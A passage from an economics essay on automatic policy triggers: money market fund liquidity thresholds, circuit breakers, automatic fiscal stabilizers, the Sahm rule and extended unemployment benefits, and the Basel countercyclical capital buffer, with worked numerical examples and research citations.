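Money market funds met all three conditions more fully than the stock market did. Funds published their level of liquid assets every day, so investors could see how close a fund was to the threshold. People who rush to sell stocks get a worse price, which discourages some of them. Fund investors could leave at almost no cost, since the lowest value that any institutional prime fund's $1 share reached in the crisis was $0.998. Each withdrawal also used up liquid assets that the fund could not easily replace.

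### Spacing, vagueness and better indicators

The simplest remedy is to move the threshold further from normal conditions. Hui Chen, one of the model's authors, told Vereckey that thresholds should reflect how much a market usually moves, so China should have set wider ones than the United States. Past data can mislead regulators because traders will react to a new threshold. If an index fell 5% on three days in a year without a circuit breaker, a 5% threshold may produce more than three halts a year.

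A more distant threshold gives people more time before they need to rush, but they still rush once it gets close. If the threshold for money market funds had been 20% instead of 30%, the fund with $36 million of liquid assets could have paid out $20 million before crossing it, more than twice as much. In March 2020, investors withdrew proportionally more than that from the average institutional prime fund. A more distant threshold also misses more crises.

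Regulators could instead keep the threshold vague. Li and colleagues cite theoretical work in which precise public information makes runs worse because investors know when others will leave. But a cautious investor who knows only that the threshold is between 30% and 35% may leave at 37%. The fund rule was already vague about the response. Nobody knew whether a fund below 30% would restrict withdrawals, and investors ran anyway. Stock exchanges also need a published number so that they can all halt trading at the same time. Winkelmann (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between the appeal of simple, transparent rules and the bad incentives they create.

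Another option is to use an indicator that people cannot easily move. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, found that the magnet effect was milder in their model when high volatility triggered the halt instead of a low price. Chen similarly wanted regulators to look for direct signs that trading had become disorderly. Traders affect these measures too, but a large sale lowers a price more predictably than it worsens them. A household cannot move the national unemployment rate to get a recession payment sooner. A circuit breaker, however, has to respond to trading, so traders will always have some influence over any indicator fast enough to be useful.

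Regulators can also reduce what people gain by acting early. A short halt does this for share traders, provided the next threshold is far enough away. For money market funds, the Federal Reserve weakened the link between withdrawals and the indicator. From 23 March 2020 it lent to banks that bought assets from the funds, so the funds could pay investors without running down their liquid assets. Over the next two weeks, daily flows at institutional prime funds improved by about 1.5% of assets, and funds with the least liquid assets recovered most. This worked but required a central bank willing to step in. In 2023 the SEC removed the incentive itself by repealing the rule that let a fund charge its investors or lock them in when it crossed a liquidity threshold.

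## Automatic fiscal stabilizers

Automatic stabilizers are the taxes and spending programmes that support incomes in a downturn without new legislation. Most have no threshold, so investors cannot rush to act before one is reached. They respond to each household's own circumstances, so total support grows as a slump spreads.

### One household's lost income

In an invented example, an American couple each earn $1,000 a week. One of them is out of work for 26 weeks, so the household loses $26,000 in pay. States typically aim for unemployment insurance to replace half of a worker's earlier wages, though some pay less, according to *Economic Downturns* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The worker in this example gets the full half. The couple pay 12% income tax on each extra dollar of income, including benefits, and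 about 8% payroll tax on wages only.

| | Effect on the couple's income |
|---|---|
| Lost pay | −$26,000 |
| Unemployment insurance | +$13,000 |
| Lower income tax (12% of $13,000) | +$1,560 |
| Lower payroll tax (8% of $26,000) | +$2,080 |
| Income after tax and benefits | −$9,360 |

Lower taxes and unemployment insurance offset 64% of the loss, and the couple bear the other 36%. If their employers had instead cut both partners' hours by a quarter for a year, the couple would have lost the same $26,000, but each partner would usually have earned too much to claim benefits. Lower taxes would then have offset only 20% of the loss.

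Germany covers this second case with short-time work. The government pays workers 60% of their net income for the hours they lose, or 67% if they have children. In the first two months of the pandemic, claims covered about a fifth of the German labour force. German unemployment rose only from 3.3% to 3.5% between February and April 2020, while the American rate rose from 3.5% to 14.8%. That comparison exaggerates the difference in lost work, because Germans on short time still count as employed. GAO also cites research on Italy finding that such support kept workers in unproductive firms. Thirty-two American states and the District of Columbia have a version of the scheme, but few employers use it.

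### The size of the stabilizers

The Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget* estimates how US tax revenue moves with output, and how spending on unemployment insurance, Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes) and SNAP (food assistance) moves with unemployment. It estimates that from 1974 to 2023 the stabilizers added an average of 0.4% of potential output (what the economy can sustainably produce) to the federal deficit each year.

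The stabilizers' effect varies widely around that average. In 2012, with the economy still weak, they accounted for $386 billion of a $1,089 billion deficit. For 2024, CBO projected that they would reduce the deficit by $124 billion, because the economy was producing more than it could sustain.

Automatic stabilizers are somewhat stronger in the European Union than in the United States, mainly for people who lose their jobs. Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2012) simulated two kinds of shock in *Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis*. When everyone's income fell by the same percentage, taxes and benefits absorbed 38% of the loss in the European Union and 32% in the United States. When the loss came from unemployment, they absorbed 47% and 34%.

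Bornukova and Riera Mallol (2026) estimate that the EU's tax and benefit systems now absorb about 44% of the income lost in an unemployment shock on average, but 17% in Bulgaria and 61% in Belgium. Taxes and social security contributions provide 70% of the protection overall. These matter most for the richest fifth of households, while the poorest depend mainly on benefits, so countries with weak benefits protect their poorest households least.

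Governments can also offset their own automatic stabilizers. *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization*, by Dolls, Fuest and colleagues, found that taxes and benefits in the euro area absorbed 48% of income shocks in 2008 and 24% in 2011, once new tax and benefit decisions are included. In the United States, most states have to balance their budgets, and Brookings (2019) found that cuts in state and local government purchases more than offset the states' own automatic stabilizers.

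### How much they steady the economy

Protecting incomes steadies output only if people spend the money they would otherwise have lost. *The Significance of Federal Taxes as Automatic Stabilizers* (Auerbach and Feenberg, 2000) used American tax returns to estimate how much taxes protect incomes and how much this affects spending. In a simulated 1% change in everyone's income, income and payroll taxes absorbed 26% of the change in 1995. Growth in payroll taxes helps explain why this share was the same as in 1966, even though the top rate of income tax had fallen from 70% to about 40%.

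They then assumed that households with little wealth spend every dollar they save in tax and that other households spend none of it. On that assumption, tax changes offset about one-seventh of a shock to household income. Household income on tax returns was about 57% of national output, so tax changes offset about 8% (0.57 ÷ 7) of a shock to output. Unemployment insurance offset roughly another 2%. A shock that would have cut output by $100 billion would therefore cut it by about $90 billion. Auerbach and Feenberg thought 8% might be too high, because their method counted many high earners as having little wealth. They added that lower tax rates in a slump might encourage people to work more, which could offset between 2% and 8% of the shock, though only if jobs are available.

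In *The role of automatic stabilizers in the U.S. business cycle*, McKay and Reis (2015) estimated how much more the economy would fluctuate if the stabilizers were much smaller and everyone had adjusted to the change. In their model, households differ in wealth and can lose their jobs, firms are slow to change prices, and a central bank sets interest rates. They replaced the progressive income tax with a flat one, cut other taxes by 10%, and cut unemployment and poverty benefits by 80%. The variance of consumption rose by 12%, but the variance of output fell by about 2%.

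Benefits stabilized the economy more than the package as a whole. Cutting them alone raised the variance of output by 6% and of hours worked by 9%. Still, the stabilizers had little effect in the model because the central bank already did most of the stabilizing. When McKay and Reis made the central bank respond only weakly to inflation, removing the stabilizers raised the variance of output by 14%. They also simulated a slump with interest rates stuck at zero. Output initially fell by 4% with the stabilizers and 5% without them, and the consumption of households with little wealth fell by nearly 10% with them and 15% without.

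The model probably understates the benefits because it takes the unemployment rate as given, so supporting spending cannot save jobs in it. In a later paper, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, McKay and Reis calculated that unemployment benefits should replace 13 percentage points more of a worker's wages when their effect in steadying the economy is counted.

The two studies use different methods, but both find a modest effect on output in ordinary times. Fiscal support matters more when the central bank has little room to cut interest rates. EconoFact points out that the Federal Reserve cut rates by at least 5 percentage points in each of the seven recessions before 2020, but rates were already below 2% when the 2020 recession began.

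### Extended benefits and the look-back test

Regular unemployment insurance, which has no trigger, lasts between 12 and 28 weeks, depending on the state. The Extended Benefits programme, which Congress created in 1970, adds up to 13 weeks, or 20 in some states, when a state's unemployment is high enough to trigger it.

Federal law provides two indicators. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits as a percentage of the workers the system covers, averaged over 13 weeks. The total unemployment rate is the commonly reported unemployment rate, averaged over three months. Every state must use the first line of the table and may add the others.

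| Indicator | Threshold | Look-back test | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the previous two years | 13 |
| Insured rate (optional) | 6% | None | 13 |
| Total rate (optional) | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years | 13 |
| Total rate (optional) | 8% | Same as for 6.5% | 20 |

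The insured rate is flawed because it can fall even when nobody finds a job. Suppose 6 of every 100 covered workers are claiming benefits, and 2 of them run out of regular benefits while still unemployed. The insured rate then drops to 4%, below both thresholds.

The look-back test is meant to stop states with permanently high unemployment from paying extended benefits all the time. But it measures whether unemployment has risen recently, not how hard it is to find work. Suppose a state's total unemployment rate jumps from 5% to 10% and stays there. In the first year, the rate is twice what it was a year earlier, and in the second year it is twice what it was two years earlier. In the third year, it equals the rate in both previous years, so it fails the 110% test and the extra benefits stop, even though unemployment is still 10%.

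This became a practical problem in the slow recovery after the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two, which postponed the cut-off but left the test in place.

### Legislating around the trigger

In the recessions that began in 2007 and 2020, Congress set up separate programmes instead of relying on Extended Benefits alone. Emergency Unemployment Compensation ran from 2008 to 2013 and at its peak offered up to 53 further weeks of benefits, with more in states where unemployment was higher. It therefore had its own thresholds, but it also had an expiry date that Congress had to keep postponing.

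EconoFact reports that Congress extended the programme many times in 2010 and 2011, sometimes after letting it lapse. The longest lapse was about seven weeks, in June and July 2010. Congress later paid the missed benefits, so a person entitled to $300 a week received $2,100 late instead of losing it. Late payment did less harm than no payment would have, but people who have been out of work for more than half a year often have no savings to cover seven weeks of rent.

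The 2020 lapse cost claimants more because Congress did not make up the missed payments. The $600 weekly supplement ended in late July, and Congress did not revive it until the end of December, at $300. Someone out of work for the 22 weeks in between missed $6,600 even at the lower rate, or $4,800 if they received the six weeks of $300 payments that the president authorised from disaster funds.

The last of the special programmes expired in September 2021, on a date Congress had chosen that March. The number of households reporting that they did not have enough to eat rose steadily from October. The timing suggests that the loss of benefits contributed, though it can't show how much.

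Improvising new programmes was also expensive. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance covered self-employed and gig workers, who do not normally qualify for unemployment insurance, and at first let applicants certify their own eligibility. GAO estimates that unemployment programmes lost between $100 billion and $135 billion to fraud from April 2020 to May 2023. It argues that agencies could have applied anti-fraud controls before paying out the money if they had planned those controls in advance.

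But no trigger that economists had proposed would have matched the scale of the pandemic response. Federal relief laws provided about $4.7 trillion, more than a fifth of a year's national output. An automatic extension of ordinary unemployment insurance would have left out the self-employed. Discretion let Congress respond to a recession in which the government wanted many people to stay at home. It worked worst when Congress only had to continue an existing programme.

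### The Sahm rule

In 2019, Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, designed a trigger that would start earlier than Extended Benefits. It would start payments when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate, used to smooth out erratic movements, is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.

For example, unemployment rose just enough to pass the threshold in July 2024. The government initially reported rates of 4.0% for May, 4.1% for June and 4.3% for July, an average of 4.13%. That was 0.53 percentage points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 3.6%. If the July rate had been 4.1%, the difference would have been 0.47 points, below the threshold.

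A trigger based on the change in unemployment activates much earlier than one based on its level. Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4% and then rises by 0.2 points a month. The three-month average is 0.6 points higher by the fourth month, which satisfies the Sahm rule. The average does not pass the 6.5% threshold for Extended Benefits until the fourteenth month. GAO cites a study that also found that the Sahm rule would start extended benefits earlier in a recession, while unemployment was still low but rising.

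The same design makes the rule miss slow rises in unemployment. If the rate rose by 0.4 points a year for five years, it would end 2 points higher without meeting the condition. This matters for proposals to tie income support to gradual job losses from AI.

*Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, a summary of Sahm's plan by the policy research groups the Hamilton Project and Equitable Growth, describes the payments the trigger would start. Every adult would receive the same lump sum, and parents would receive half as much for each child. The total in the first year would be 0.7% of national output, enough to offset about half of the usual slowdown in consumer spending. People would get a second payment only if unemployment rose by 2 percentage points or more from its initial level. After the second year, and once unemployment had peaked, payments would shrink as it fell and stop when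 it was no more than 2 points above its level at the first payment.

According to the summary, the rule would have identified every recession of the previous 50 years without a false alarm. Sahm could look at those recessions when she chose the threshold, so this record is weaker evidence than success on new data would be. The first tests on new data came in 2020 and 2024.

In 2020 the rule correctly identified a recession, but Congress acted first, passing its main relief law on 27 March. The March unemployment figures were not yet high enough to meet the rule's condition, and the April figures came out only in early May. Sahm's payments would still have been useful later that year, since they would have continued without another vote. She proposed them as a first line of defence and expected Congress to add more in a severe recession.

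### The false alarm of 2024

In 2024 the indicator stayed above the threshold from July to September, then fell to 0.43 points in October and November. No recession followed. The economy grew by 2.5% that year, according to *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*, an analysis by CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits.

If Sahm's plan had been law, the July figure would have triggered a round of payments worth 0.7% of output. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* put the 2025 deficit at $1.9 trillion, or 6.2% of output, which implies an economy of roughly $30 trillion and payments of about $200 billion. With full shares for some 267 million adults and half-shares for 73 million children, that is about $660 per adult, or close to $2,000 for a couple with two children. There would have been no second payment, because unemployment did not rise by another 2 points.

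The existing stabilizers were working in the opposite direction. In the fiscal year that ended that September, CBO projected output 1% above its sustainable level and expected taxes and benefits to withdraw $124 billion from the economy. The Sahm payments would have more than offset this withdrawal and added to spending when there was little spare capacity, which risks inflation. Stabilizers without a threshold worked in the right direction in 2024 because they respond to how strong the economy is, whereas the Sahm rule responds only to a change in unemployment.

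The unemployment rate can rise without anyone losing a job. Suppose a labour force of 1,000 people has 36 unemployed, a rate of 3.6%. If six newcomers start looking for work, the rate becomes 42 ÷ 1,006, or 4.2%, enough to meet the Sahm condition if it lasts. Economists, including Sahm, thought this explained part of the rise in 2024, because immigration had enlarged the labour force.

The false alarm weakens the case for the rule but does not defeat it. One mistaken payment of $200 billion every 50 years would average $4 billion a year. The money would have gone to households, though it would have added to public debt and carried some risk of inflation. In a real recession, payments that arrive several months earlier could preserve many jobs. The rule has given one correct signal and one false one since 2019, which is too few to tell how often it will be wrong.

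### Designing a better trigger

After reviewing the research and interviewing 21 experts, GAO concluded that automatic support works best when it is timely, temporary, targeted and predictable. These aims conflict, since paying quickly leaves less time to check who is eligible. Withdrawing help gradually spares households a sudden drop in income but costs more and makes the programme harder to run.

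The experts preferred unemployment data to national output figures, which come out later. GAO also mentions research suggesting that job vacancy data could give an even faster signal. GAO found no single trigger that suits every programme. If there is a false alarm, for example, a household payment is a one-off cost, but a change to food assistance may require every state to set up new computer systems and then undo them a few months later.

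GAO's formula for Medicaid guards against false alarms by requiring a broad downturn. Federal aid to the states would rise only after the three-month average share of people in work had been lower than a year earlier in at least 26 states for two months in a row. Trouble in a few large states could not trigger it. The requirement would delay aid somewhat and might exclude a severe regional slump.

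Canada adjusts its unemployment insurance much more finely. Every month, it calculates a three-month average unemployment rate for each of 62 regions, and that rate determines how long people must have worked to qualify, how much they receive and for how long. Workers keep the rules that applied when they filed their claim, so nobody loses benefits partway through because the regional rate has fallen.

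### Cost, targeting and control

Sahm's payments would go to people who had lost nothing as well as those who had lost their jobs. This is a serious weakness, since people on low incomes are more likely to spend extra money, and the most effective stabilizers in McKay and Reis's model were payments to people without work. Supporters answer that broad payments are simple and quick, and that people spend more of a large, noticeable lump sum than of a payment that is smaller or spread out over time. Extended unemployment benefits are better targeted, but they miss people who lose hours or self-employed income. A government could use both, with a smaller universal payment than Sahm proposed.

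The cost of a trigger is easier to defend if Congress would have spent the money anyway, because the trigger then mostly changes when the spending happens. In a mild downturn that Congress might have ignored, the trigger adds spending, and the Hamilton Project and Equitable Growth suggest pairing it with higher taxes or lower benefits in good times. Automatic stabilizers have not been the main source of American deficits. From 1974 to 2023, deficits averaged 3.6% of potential output, and CBO estimates that they would have averaged 3.2% without the stabilizers.

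A state that knows federal aid will arrive in every recession has less reason to build up its own reserves. GAO suggests requiring states to keep reserves or match the federal money, or giving the aid as loans.

Some legislators may object that a trigger spends money no sitting member has voted for. Congress would keep formal control, since it could repeal or suspend the trigger by ordinary law, but the trigger would change what happens when Congress cannot agree. In summer 2020, supporters of the $600 supplement needed a majority in both chambers and the president's signature to continue it, and the payments stopped when they failed to get them. With a trigger, opponents would have needed the votes to end the payments. This would shift power toward supporters of the spending, so people who expect to oppose it can reasonably resist a trigger.

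### Why legislatures seldom adopt triggers

GAO published its Medicaid formula in 2011, and Congress had not enacted it by February 2025. Time inconsistency explains little of this, because Congress was willing to help in each of the three recessions up to 2020, though it never arranged to do so automatically. EconoFact notes that each time Congress sent out cheques, extended unemployment insurance and gave states extra money through Medicaid.

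One likely reason is that politicians get more credit for a payment they have just voted for than for one that an earlier Congress arranged. Temporary programmes are also useful in bargaining. The law that renewed emergency unemployment benefits in December 2010 also extended the income tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. If the benefits had continued automatically, supporters of the tax cuts would have had less to offer in exchange. A trigger can also add to projected spending years before a recession, whereas an emergency bill adds nothing until the emergency arrives. States normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, which gives them a reason to avoid the looser optional thresholds.

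A simpler explanation also fits the record, that many legislators want less of this spending. In 2025 Congress considered making food assistance less responsive to recessions. SNAP limits how long adults without dependants can receive help unless they work, and states can ask to suspend the limit where jobs are scarce. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2025) reported in *Proposed SNAP cuts would permanently undermine recession readiness and responsiveness* that the bill then before Congress would allow suspensions only in counties with unemployment of at least 10%. The national rate barely reached 10% in the long slump after 2008. States already shared the cost of running SNAP, and the bill would also make them pay part of the benefits for the first time, which would strain their budgets most in a recession.

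The final act became law that July. By March 2026 SNAP enrolment had fallen by 4 million, according to Equitable Growth's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, one year later*. Enrolment also depends on the job market, so the act may not account for the whole fall. But a programme that reaches fewer people in ordinary times has a smaller base to expand from in the next recession.

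## The countercyclical capital buffer

The countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) depends even more than food assistance on what happens in good times, because in a crisis regulators can release only the capital they have already made banks build up. Regulators decide when to build up the buffer and when to release it, with an international formula to guide them, so the CCyB's record is a test of guided discretion.

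### How losses reduce lending

Suppose a bank has $10 of capital and $100 of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 10%. Regulators require 9%: a minimum of 4.5%, a permanent buffer of 2.5% and a countercyclical buffer of 2%. The bank then loses $2 on bad loans, and its ratio drops to about 8%.

The bank could sell new shares, but investors pay little for shares in a bank that may have more losses. It could also lend less. With $8 of capital, it can meet a 9% requirement on at most $89 of assets, so it would have to cut $11 of loans to make up for $1 of missing capital. If regulators release the CCyB, the requirement falls to 7%, so the bank's 8% is more than enough and it could expand its assets to $114.

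If the bank stayed at 8% without a release, it would face the automatic limits on payouts but would not have to close, because the 4.5 points above the minimum are buffers. In Britain, a bank with at least three-quarters of its buffers left can pay out 60% of its profits, according to the Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's approach to setting the countercyclical capital buffer* (2023). The limit falls to 40%, 20% and then zero as the buffers shrink. The bank in the example has 3.5 of its 4.5 points left, or 78%, so it could still pay out 60%.

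Banks try hard to avoid drawing on their buffers because they fear closer supervision and investors' reactions. Most keep some spare capital above the requirement, which regulators call headroom. *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Miettinen and Nier, 2025), a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), cites two studies of lending during the pandemic, by Berrospide, Gupta and Seay on American banks and by Couaillier and colleagues on European banks. In both, banks with little headroom cut lending more than banks with plenty. The American banks with little headroom cut lending to small and medium-sized firms while protecting their large clients.

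Canada uses a different buffer partly for this reason. Its regulators can raise and lower the buffer much like the CCyB, but a bank that draws on it faces no automatic limits on payouts. The drawback is that it covers only the largest domestic banks, whereas the CCyB also applies to foreign banks' lending in a country.

A single bank may be prudent to lend less in a recession. But if many banks do so to defend their capital ratios, sound firms lose credit and then cut jobs or default, which causes new losses at the banks. The Bank of England therefore expects to cut the countercyclical capital buffer when banks might otherwise restrict lending by more than the economic outlook justifies.

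Raising the buffer in good times should do much less harm, because profitable banks can meet a higher requirement by keeping some of their profits. Miettinen and Nier describe a model by Lang and Menno in which a gradual increase makes loans only slightly more expensive. Releasing the buffer when banks are short of capital can affect lending about ten times as much.

### The Basel formula

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) contains a formula, known as the buffer guide, for the size of the buffer. Regulators first add up the debts of households and non-financial companies and divide the total by annual output (GDP). They include bonds and loans from non-bank lenders, because a credit boom can hurt banks even if others financed it. They leave out government debt, which tends to rise in recessions and would make credit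 booms harder to detect.

They then subtract the ratio's long-run trend. The result is the credit-to-GDP gap, g, in percentage points. The last step turns the gap into a buffer, b, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

- b = 0 if g is 2 or less
- b = 2.5 × (g − 2)/8 if g is between 2 and 10
- b = 2.5 if g is 10 or more

If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the guide gives a buffer of 2.5% × 4/8 = 1.25%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, all in that country, would need $1.25 billion of extra capital.

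A bank that lends in several countries applies the average of those countries' rates, weighted by how much it lends to borrowers in each. If half its lending is in a country with a rate of 2% and half in one with a rate of 1%, its own rate is 1.5%. Foreign banks therefore can't undercut local ones by escaping the local buffer. A country may set a rate above 2.5%, but other countries don't have to apply the excess to their banks.

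To estimate the trend, regulators use the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard statistical method for drawing a smooth line through data. If y is the credit ratio in each quarter and τ is the trend, the filter chooses the values of τ that minimize

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λΣ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows as the line moves away from the data, and the second grows as the line bends. A larger λ therefore gives a smoother line. Economists usually set λ at 1,600 for business cycles in quarterly data. The Basel Committee chose 400,000 because credit booms and busts last much longer. Each quarter's trend uses only data up to that quarter, since regulators have to decide without knowing what comes next.

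Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the buffer, so the indicator has to signal a crisis at least a year ahead, and preferably earlier. Miettinen and Nier note that research after the 2008 crisis found the credit gap to be the best single warning sign two to three years ahead.

### Why Basel did not make the formula binding

The Basel Committee tested the gap against other indicators, including economic growth, share and property prices, bank profits and losses, and credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay). The gap did best, but the committee warned that it does not work well in every country at all times.

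One problem is that the gap can rise when output falls. Suppose credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 149%. The gap is 1 point, so the guide gives a buffer of zero. If output then falls by 5% while debts stay the same, the ratio rises to 158%. With the trend almost unchanged, the gap is about 9 points and the guide gives a buffer of 2.2%. A binding formula would then require regulators to announce a large increase in capital requirements during a recession.

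The gap is also a poor guide to when a crisis has begun, because credit can keep growing for a while after trouble starts. Property and share prices, by contrast, tend to fall back towards their trends well before banks come under strain, so a rule based on them would release the buffer too early. Credit spreads rose quickly in the 2008 crisis, but in earlier American data they pointed to more stress in the mild recession of 2001 than in the banking troubles around 1990.

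No indicator in the tests worked well for both building up the buffer and releasing it, so a fully automatic buffer would have needed a separate trigger for each. The Basel Committee instead asked regulators to calculate and publish the credit-to-GDP gap, treat it as a starting point and explain their decisions. *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), which restates the committee's principles, keeps this approach and adds that regulators can hold a buffer in normal times as protection against sudden shocks unrelated to credit.

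European regulators departed freely from the Basel guide, even though publishing it made departures visible and so might have limited their discretion. In *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, Döme and Sigmund found that they followed neither the guide nor the indicators recommended by the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) surveyed 33 advanced economies in *The countercyclical capital buffer* and similarly concluded that decisions rested more on judgement than on rules and guides.

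### How a past boom distorts the trend

The gap is measured against a trend that includes past booms. In a long boom, the filter counts part of the rise in credit as trend, which makes the trend steeper. After the boom ends, credit falls or stagnates while the trend stays high or keeps rising.

Suppose a country's credit-to-GDP ratio climbs from 100% to 160% in a boom and then drops to 140%, by which time the estimated trend is 155%. The gap is −15 points. Even if the trend stopped rising, the ratio could grow by 17 points before the guide rose above zero. At 3 points a year, that would take almost six years, and longer if the trend kept rising. A new boom could be well under way by then.

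In Greece, an extreme case, the credit-to-GDP gap has been negative since the third quarter of 2012 and was still −21 percentage points in the third quarter of 2025, according to a Bank of Greece assessment reported by To Manifesto. The buffer guide has therefore been zero for more than a decade.

Miettinen and Nier argue that negative gaps help explain why so few countries had a buffer to release in 2020. Regulators were free to ignore the guide, but some felt unable to act when the official indicator was so far below zero. It would be hard to separate the guide's influence from other reasons for delay.

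The paper *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the gap, arguing that it has been a robust single indicator of growing financial risk across many countries and crises, and that some critics misunderstand its purpose. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the gap for missing the pandemic, which had nothing to do with a credit boom. It does not answer the objection that the gap may fail to show a new boom in the years after a bust.

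Excessive credit may also not be the right thing to measure. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, used data from EU countries to argue that the gap is not always the best indicator for making the buffer large enough to cover banks' loan losses. Even a perfect measure of credit booms would miss other possible causes of such losses, such as the jumps in interest rates, exchange rates or commodity prices that Miettinen and Nier point out.

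### The record up to the pandemic

Norway and Sweden set the first positive rates in 2013 and 2014. Most countries kept the default of zero, which the Reserve Bank of Australia describes as the usual setting until risks are elevated. By the end of 2019, 15 of the 33 economies in Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer's survey had announced a positive rate, eight of them at 2% or more.

Miettinen and Nier count about 85 jurisdictions worldwide with a framework for the buffer, but only 17 with a positive rate when the pandemic began. The number with a buffer in force may have been even lower, because their figures include increases that regulators had announced but banks did not yet have to meet.

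Eleven of the 17 regulators that had a buffer released all of it. Sweden, for example, cut its rate from 2.5% to zero. The other six kept at least part, including Norway, which cut its rate from 2.5% to 1%, and Hong Kong, which cut from 2% to 1%. Slovakia waited to see what its large banks would do about dividends before it lowered its rate. The Czech Republic cited its restrictions on dividends as a reason for making only a partial cut.

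This went better than some had expected. Supervisors responsible for the safety of individual banks might have wanted to hold on to the capital, but Miettinen and Nier found no sign that such reluctance prevented releases. The problem was that most regulators had not built up a buffer in the preceding years.

The United States had the legal framework but kept its rate at zero throughout these years, so it had no buffer to release in March 2020. Some countries in this position relaxed other rules instead, such as the standards for reporting bad loans. That can help a bank for a time, but it also hides losses from investors and the public. Releasing a buffer lowers the capital requirement openly, without changing how the bank reports its loans.

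### Britain's increases and cuts

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee used the buffer more than most regulators did, and its decisions show how much the year's notice matters. In March 2016 it raised the rate from zero to 0.5%, effective 29 March 2017, as A&O Shearman's *UK Countercyclical Buffer Rate Increased from 2017* (2016) reported. In July 2016, after Britain voted to leave the European Union, it put the rate back to zero, so banks never had to meet the increase.

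The committee tried again in June 2017, when consumer credit was growing much faster than household incomes. Mazars' *FPC’s Announcement on the Countercyclical Capital Buffer* gives June 2018 as the date for the new rate of 0.5%. A further increase took the rate to 1%.

In December 2019 the committee decided to double the rate to 2%, which it now considered the right level for ordinary times, partly because a large buffer is difficult to build quickly. It did not think risks had risen. UK Finance's *With greater additional CCyB resilience comes lower Pillar 2A add-ons* mentions a speech in which a committee member said that Britain would have needed a CCyB of 3.5% to 5% before the 2008 crisis, and that getting there from 1% would be difficult. Even 3.5% is above the Basel formula's maximum of 2.5%.

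The rate was due to rise from 1% to 2% on 16 December 2020, but in March 2020 the committee cut it to zero. This released the 1% that banks already had to hold and cancelled the further 1% that they had been preparing for. For a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets in Britain, the cut immediately lowered the requirement by £1 billion, and the bank could also drop its plans to raise another £1 billion by December.

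In four years, the committee had now cancelled two increases before they took effect. Cancelling an increase still helps, because banks start to build up capital before the deadline. But it gives less relief than releasing a buffer that is fully in place.

The committee also tried to reassure banks that the cut would last. In June 2020 it repeated that it expected to keep the rate at zero until at least March 2021 unless the outlook changed materially, according to LexBlog's *BoE record of the Financial Policy Committee June 2020* (2020). It said the pace of any later increase would depend on how much capital banks had lost and how well they could rebuild it while still lending. This was a conditional forecast, so it bound the committee only through its reputation.

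### Whether releasing the buffer supported lending

Bank lending held up in 2020, unlike in the 2008 crisis. That alone is weak evidence of the CCyB's effect, since governments were guaranteeing loans, central banks were cutting interest rates and many firms urgently needed cash.

Researchers therefore compared banks within the same country. All of them could use the same loan guarantees, but a release mattered more to a bank close to its capital requirement than to one with capital well above it. If lending held up better at banks that gained more from the release, the release is a plausible cause. Miettinen and Nier review several studies of this kind. Couaillier and colleagues, studying the euro area, and Wong and colleagues, in a 2022 study of Hong Kong, both found that releases supported lending, especially at banks that had been close to their requirements.

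These comparisons can still mislead if banks with little headroom also made more use of government support. A British study of new mortgages by Mathur, Naylor and Rajan largely avoids this problem because the government's other pandemic relief did not cover those loans. Banks with less headroom had stricter lending standards, and banks that gained more from the CCyB cut were more likely to keep making riskier types of loan. This is good evidence that capital requirements affected lending decisions, but it does not show whether all of those riskier loans were worth making.

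Dursun-de Neef, Schandlbauer and Wittig compared EU countries and found that releases had sizable effects on lending, particularly where loan guarantees were less generous. One would expect this because guaranteed loans require less capital. At a 9% requirement, an unguaranteed $100 business loan requires $9 of capital. If the government guarantees 80% of the loan and regulators treat that part as riskless, the loan requires only $1.80, so lowering the requirement makes much less difference. The two policies partly substituted for each other, which makes it hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

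The clearest figure comes from an earlier crisis, in 2008, when a rule change by Slovenian regulators lowered capital requirements by nearly 1 percentage point of risk-weighted assets on average. Sivec and Volk found that firms received 11% more credit if their bank's buffer after the change was 1 percentage point larger. Banks that gained more also set aside more money for bad loans, so they did not use all of the relief to lend. Pandemic support schemes can't explain this result. But Slovenia has a small banking system, and the measure was not a CCyB, because regulators had not built up a buffer to release.

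A difference in lending between banks may also overstate the effect on lending across the whole economy. Suppose two banks each lend $100 million, and after a buffer release one lends $105 million and the other $95 million. The first now lends 11% more than the second, but total lending has not changed.

From 2000, Spanish banks had to set aside extra provisions in good times to cover later losses. Jiménez and colleagues found that this reduced credit only temporarily, because firms could borrow from other banks. In the crisis, firms could not easily switch banks, and those whose banks had larger provisions were more likely to survive and keep their workers. However, the losses were large compared with the provisions, which the banks eventually used up.

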